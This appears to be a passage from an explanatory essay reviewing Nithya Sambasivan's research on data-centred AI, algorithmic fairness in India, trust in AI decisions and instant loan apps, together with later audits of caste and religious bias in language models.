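The most serious objection comes from the history of AI. The AI researcher Rich Sutton has argued that building human knowledge of a field into AI systems holds back progress, citing chess, Go, computer vision and language, where general learning methods overtook systems that relied on specialists. Speech researchers have an old joke that the recogniser improves every time they fire a linguist. Data Cascades quotes it as a sign of hostility to expertise, but the joke lasted because it was partly true.

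Narayanan and Kapoor reply to Sutton in their Normal Tech essay. They accept the record in chess and Go, where everyone agrees on what counts as winning. But in one study they describe, a team of data scientists working on car financing struggled even to define what their model should predict. They add that vision and language systems can do well on benchmarks and still reproduce harmful stereotypes from their training data.

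General-purpose models have improved greatly since that reply, so Sutton's argument now applies more widely than it did in 2022. But he and Sambasivan are partly addressing different questions. Sutton asks how to design a system that learns, while Sambasivan asks where the data comes from and who decides what a correct answer is. A more powerful model would not have saved the poaching project, because most of the attacks were missing from its data.

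Vanschoren's own slides also include a challenge to the emphasis on data quality. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot to match ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, in size and number of categories, but with different pictures and noisier labels. Models scored lower on ImageNot, but their ranking stayed the same. Vanschoren takes this to mean that noise hardly matters for comparing models, although bias does. The slides also include a contrary result, in which cleaner labels put a smaller image model ahead of a larger one.

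If the ImageNot result holds generally, it helps someone choose between models. But a hospital also needs to know whether the chosen model works on its own patients, and a lower score matters there. The poaching records had a bias problem in any case, since whole groups of attacks could be missing from them.

### What Sambasivan means by "safer" AI

In the abstracts of these talks, Sambasivan says that moving away from model centrism would build "safer and more robust systems for all", a phrase that also ends the Data Cascades abstract. Safety here means protecting people and animals from a system's mistakes. For example, a developer in West Africa told the interviewers that a patient may go blind if a model misses an eye disease. To make systems safer, Sambasivan proposes better data, closer work with field experts and continued checks after launch.

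Neither Data Cascades nor the talk abstracts discuss catastrophic risk from AI or alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Data Cascades cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential paper on accidents in machine learning, but only to support a passing remark about developers who rush to a proof of concept. These sources don't show what Sambasivan thinks about the larger risks.

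## Interviews in India about fairness and trust in AI

In her talks on model centrism, Sambasivan says AI developers neglect fairness, data and expertise. Her work on fairness questions a standard method in which researchers choose the groups to protect, such as women or an ethnic minority. They then compare how often a system makes mistakes about each group, or how often each group gets a good outcome. If the gap is too large, they change the data or the model until it narrows.

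One common measure, "equal opportunity", compares groups only on how often people who deserve a good outcome get it. In an invented example, a lending app's developers test its model on 1,000 people who would all repay a loan and find that it refuses women twice as often as men. They adjust the model until the rates match.

| People who would repay | Number | Get no loan | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
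| Men in the data | 700 | 70 | 10% |
| Women in the data, before the adjustment | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| Women in the data, after the adjustment | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| All women, including 300 without phones | 600 | 330 | 55% |

The app now passes the test, but another 300 women who would also repay never appear in its records because they have no phones. More than half of the women who would repay still get no loan, and the test misses this because it counts only people in the data.

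### The 2021 fairness study

Such gaps are routine in India, according to *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021). Sambasivan wrote the paper with Google colleagues Erin Arnesen, Ben Hutchinson, Tulsee Doshi and Vinodkumar Prabhakaran for FAccT, the ACM conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. By their count, only one of the 138 papers at the conference in 2019 and 2020 dealt substantially with a non-Western setting.

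The team interviewed 36 experts by video for an hour each: 11 computer scientists, nine activists, six specialists in law and public policy, five scholars of science and technology, two development economists, two sociologists and a journalist. All had worked for 10 to 30 years with marginalised communities or on social justice, and 24 of them lived in India. The team also analysed AI deployments and policies in India from 2009, when the biometric identity scheme Aadhaar began, using news reports, policy documents, community media and earlier research.

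Interviewing experts made sense when few public systems were in use and the people affected might not know that an algorithm was involved. But people who campaign against injustice are more likely to know about a system's failures than its successes. The paper also mostly reports what "many" or "several" respondents said, so it cannot show how common a problem is.

Its first finding is that Indian data is often unreliable. Fairness tests assume that each record describes one person, but a male head of household may answer a survey for the women in it, and the surveyor records his answers as theirs. Phone numbers are just as unreliable for identifying people, as Sambasivan's fieldwork on shared phones had suggested. In lending, for example, some apps judged borrowers by whether they called their parents daily, stored more than 58 contacts or played car-racing games. One interviewee had studied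 women who expected such scoring to disadvantage them and so borrowed in the names of male relatives and repaid the loans. Their repayments improve the men's records, so collecting more data could make the bias worse.

The second finding is that AI makers apply double standards. Interviewees said that both Indian and foreign developers tested intrusive products on Indians, who had little means of complaint. Supervisors in the cities of Panchkula and Nagpur gave sanitation workers trackers with a microphone, camera and GPS. Many of the workers were Dalits, the group at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, and some of the women avoided using toilets at work for fear of the camera. The evidence about developers' motives is second-hand, since the team chose its interviewees for their work on social justice rather than for building these products. Sambasivan later interviewed developers who called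 field experts lazy or corrupt, which somewhat supports this evidence.

The third finding is that officials and the media aspire to AI without questioning it. Delhi's police used a facial recognition system that reportedly had very low accuracy and could not tell boys from girls. Interviewees described how one such system expanded from finding criminals to finding missing children and then to arresting protesters. Officials defended the technology as neutral because it "does not see faith". Sambasivan and colleagues answer that a system can burden some groups even without data on who belongs to them. Muslims, for example, were 14 per cent of the population but 20 per cent of prisoners awaiting trial in 2015.

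The paper is slightly imprecise about this example. It describes the arrest of more than a thousand protesters in January 2020, but it cites a March 2020 news report whose headline is about police identifying 1,100 people at a riot.

### The research agenda

The paper's agenda has three parts, called recontextualising, empowering and enabling. Recontextualising means not trusting Indian datasets until someone has checked them, and testing models for bias by caste, religion and other divisions in Indian society. It also means adapting fairness measures to "reservations", the quotas that India's constitution allows for Dalits, Adivasis (indigenous peoples) and other disadvantaged groups. A quota fixes a group's share of places, while the measure known as equal opportunity compares how often deserving people in each group succeed, so a college could satisfy one without satisfying the other.

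Empowering means letting communities help decide what a system is for and what counts as fair, and building the system to work on cheap phones and for people who cannot read. Enabling means supporting the journalists, campaigners, courts and researchers who could hold AI makers to account, and publishing enough about datasets and models for them to do so.

The first part of the agenda leaves a serious problem unsolved. Testing a model for caste bias requires knowing people's castes or guessing them from surnames, but the same information makes discrimination easier. The paper leaves its question about the risks of identifying caste unanswered. According to the paper, India also has no large public dataset of names comparable to the US census lists that American researchers use. Overall, the agenda is more useful for identifying what a fairness test leaves out than for deciding what a developer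 should do next.

### Fairness beyond Western populations

Sambasivan and her co-authors warn against "a general theory of algorithmic fairness based on the study of Western populations", mainly because fairness research takes much of its vocabulary from American law and its ideas of justice from Western philosophy, especially the work of John Rawls. Other traditions start from different concerns, such as the repair of caste inequality, which B. R. Ambedkar, the leader of the Dalit movement, put first.

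They also argue that fairness tests depend on institutions, because measuring a system's bias achieves little if nobody can inspect the system or force its owner to change it. In the United States, researchers could examine facial recognition systems, reporters publicised the failures, companies responded and some lawmakers imposed bans.

The argument about institutions is the stronger of the two. A measure that comes from American law could still work in India, so a critic has to show where it gives the wrong answer. The paper gives some good examples. Postcodes can reveal race in segregated Western cities, but in many Indian postcodes slums stand beside expensive houses. A fraud detector based on family households may flag a household of Hijras, a community of transgender and intersex people who often live together.

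Caste, reservations and Hijra households are particular to India or South Asia. Much of the rest also applies in the West, where poor people are missing from datasets and public agencies buy systems that outsiders cannot inspect. The paper acknowledges that its concerns are "certainly not limited to India" and says that engineers are mostly privileged everywhere. It includes no matching study of a Western country, so it cannot show how much worse things are in India. The American bans also make the West's handling of bias look better than it usually is.

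The warning still holds, since a theory tested in one region may fail in another. That includes a theory based only on India, and the authors say they want general approaches that communities can adapt to local needs.

### Trust in AI decisions

The 2021 paper cites an international survey in which Indians were the most likely to call AI "exciting" and "mostly good for society". In *Because AI is 100% right and safe*, Kapania, Siy and colleagues (2022) studied how such optimism affects people's judgement. Sambasivan was the last author of this CHI paper, which combined 32 interviews in India with a survey of 459 people there.

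In the survey, 79.2 per cent of respondents said they would accept decisions made by AI. Kapania and colleagues call their finding "AI authority", meaning that people regard AI as entitled to influence their actions without adequate evidence of its abilities. They describe four attitudes that leave users vulnerable: faith in the system, forgiveness of its errors, self-blame when something goes wrong, and gratitude. A developer who sees few complaints could therefore wrongly conclude that a product works well, so the researchers ask developers to reconsider how they measure success.

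The study has no respondents outside India, so it cannot show that Indians trust AI more than other people do. It also cannot show whether their trust leads to bad decisions. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites the study as evidence of deference, and cites a separate 2024 experiment in which people who followed AI advice without scrutiny made worse decisions.

Public attitudes may also have changed since 2022. Most people then had little experience of chatbots, and someone who has since seen one produce made-up facts may be less inclined to think AI is always right.

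### Instant loan apps

The second study of users was about loans that people had actually sought. For *How Platform-User Power Relations Shape Algorithmic Accountability*, Ramesh, Wang and colleagues (2022) interviewed 29 users of instant loan apps, 16 men and 13 women, mainly from the southern states of Karnataka and Tamil Nadu. Divya Ramesh did the work as an intern at Google. The other authors included Vaishnav Kameswaran and Sambasivan, whom the paper lists as "Unaffiliated".

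The apps lend small sums, often between 500 and 100,000 rupees (about $7 to $1,500), to people whom banks turn away. Their models assess borrowers partly from phone data such as location and financial text messages. The team recruited participants through an agency and through other participants, and chose people who varied in age, gender, experience with the apps and success in getting loans. The interviews were in English, Kannada, Tamil or Hindi and lasted 55 minutes on average. All the participants had lost significant income in the pandemic.

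These borrowers mostly felt that they owed the app something, although most research on accountability assumes that people who learn how a system harmed them will object. They accepted its terms without reading them, and some treated their contacts and photographs as collateral, like gold pledged for a loan. The apps often deducted 20 to 25 per cent in fees before paying out, so a borrower who took 10,000 rupees might receive 7,500 and owe interest as well. One woman saw such charges as a fair price for getting money in five minutes.

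Some lenders were abusive. One man's lender sent his photograph and loan details to his friends and family. He lost friends and his job, and attempted suicide. Even so, very few participants criticised the apps. A woman whose application failed without explanation assumed that she had made a typing mistake.

Ramesh and colleagues conclude that publishing more information about an algorithm will not make its owner accountable if users depend on the loans and blame themselves. They propose educating the public about AI, creating anonymous online spaces where borrowers can compare experiences and act together, and working with communities to define harm. They also call on practitioners to reflect on their responsibility.

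The interviews support the point about self-blame well, but some of the gratitude has a simpler explanation. One participant had paid a local moneylender 500 rupees in interest on a one-month loan of 2,000. An app later charged the same person 300 rupees and allowed three months. For such a borrower, the app may have been the better choice, however badly it treated others. Several participants also saw the research as a chance to thank the loan companies, which may have made them less willing to complain.

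Lenders used borrowers' contact lists to shame them, which they could also have done if a clerk had approved the loan, so much of the harm had little to do with machine learning. Rules on debt collection and on access to phone data would probably help these borrowers more than an explanation of the credit model.

The study supports one claim in the 2021 fairness paper. A participant borrowed through her husband's phone because she suspected the app would offer him more, and she advised a friend to do the same.

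### Audits of caste and religious bias

Researchers have since tested language models for biases that the field had neglected, according to the 2021 paper. They use the usual method of comparing groups, but compare Indian groups instead of Western ones. They have found large gaps, which supports the paper's criticism of the field's choice of groups. The results also suggest that the method works in India when researchers choose suitable groups, at least for software that anyone can query.

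In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. They identified the castes and religions in the stories by hand and compared them with census figures. In birth stories from a plain request, the share of "general" castes, those outside the official disadvantaged categories, was higher than their share of the population by 54 percentage points in Uttar Pradesh and 34 in Odisha. Hindus were also overrepresented in all four states.

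When asked for "another" or "a different" story, the model changed the castes erratically and sometimes overcorrected. Seth and colleagues suspect that it turns a small majority in its training data into near-total dominance because it tends to produce whatever is most likely. If they are right, more diverse data will not be enough to solve the problem. They could not inspect the training data, so this is a conjecture, but it fits the 2021 paper's doubts about achieving fairness by "fixing" datasets. Kentaro Toyama, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, had worked with Sambasivan on earlier studies, so the two papers are not entirely independent.

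In a second audit, *Sima AIunty*, Naik, Kar and colleagues (2026) took real profiles from an Indian matrimonial site and varied the caste and income in them. They then had five families of models rate the matches from the viewpoint of a bride or groom of a stated caste. The models rated same-caste matches up to about 30 per cent higher than others. Ratings fell as the distance between castes grew, with an additional penalty for Dalits.

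The models had to rate things like social acceptance, and families in India often reject marriages between castes. Only about 5 per cent of marriages crossed caste lines in a 2012 survey. A low rating may therefore be an accurate prediction of prejudice, though a matchmaking service that used it to rank candidates would still reinforce that prejudice. Results also vary by task. In the 2025 stories, GPT-4 Turbo portrayed more marriages between castes than actually occur.

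In the broadest audit (*RupeeBias*, 2026), Nair, Talaviya and colleagues put 39,150 questions about salaries, raises, job offers and freelance prices to nine models. The questions varied one detail about a person at a time, such as caste, religion or disability. Answers to otherwise identical questions differed by 20.2 per cent on average. This measure divides the gap between two answers by their average, so salary estimates of 1,000,000 and 1,200,000 rupees differ by 18.2 per cent.

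The 20.2 per cent is calculated without regard to which person got the higher figure, so it does not show how much any group was disadvantaged. A model that answered erratically would score badly without favouring anyone. Sarvam 105B, developed in India, had the largest average gap at 37.9 per cent, but its ranking of castes was not consistent enough to be statistically significant. AI developed in India is evidently not fair by default, though this model's gap may come mostly from erratic answers.

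Nair and colleagues therefore also checked whether models consistently ranked the same groups high or low. For caste, eight of the nine models did so to a statistically significant degree in English. The pattern was usually stronger for disability and for differences between city and village. Several models gave higher figures to people with no disability than to people with an intellectual disability. These results are evidence of caste bias, but testing only for caste would miss some of the most consistent patterns. The results fit the argument of the 2021 paper, which listed disability and class as well as caste, better than they fit the caste-centred research that followed.

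Other researchers are trying to remove the bias. *AMBEDKAR* (2025) reports that DeepSeek V3 favoured dominant castes such as Brahmins, and presents a method that changes how a model generates text, which reduced measured caste bias in several smaller models. Some of the test material is questionable. One example treats it as harmful when a model names the Kshatriyas, traditionally the caste of rulers and warriors, as India's nobility, but this could be a historical description.

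Sambasivan and her co-authors had warned that localising model fairness alone could be "window dressing", and none of these audits tests that claim. The audits examine what a model writes, while the 2021 paper was also about people who never reach the model and have nobody to complain to. The audits show that part of the paper's agenda is under way. The *RupeeBias* team is based in India, one member works for the agency that runs Aadhaar, and the team has published its questions for others to use.

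### Influence on Indian policy

According to her speaker biography, Sambasivan's work also influenced the Indian government's responsible AI strategy. NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, published its principles for responsible AI in late February 2021, about a week before the FAccT conference began, so any influence on that document must have come through a draft, earlier work or direct advice. A second part, on putting the principles into practice, followed in August 2021 and could have drawn on the published paper.

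The dates make the claim possible but do not confirm it, so it should count as her own account rather than an established fact. A citation in either document would show that officials had read her work, but not that it changed the policy. In June 2022, the loan app paper, which she co-wrote, described the national AI strategy's guidelines on accountability as lacking sufficient means of enforcement.
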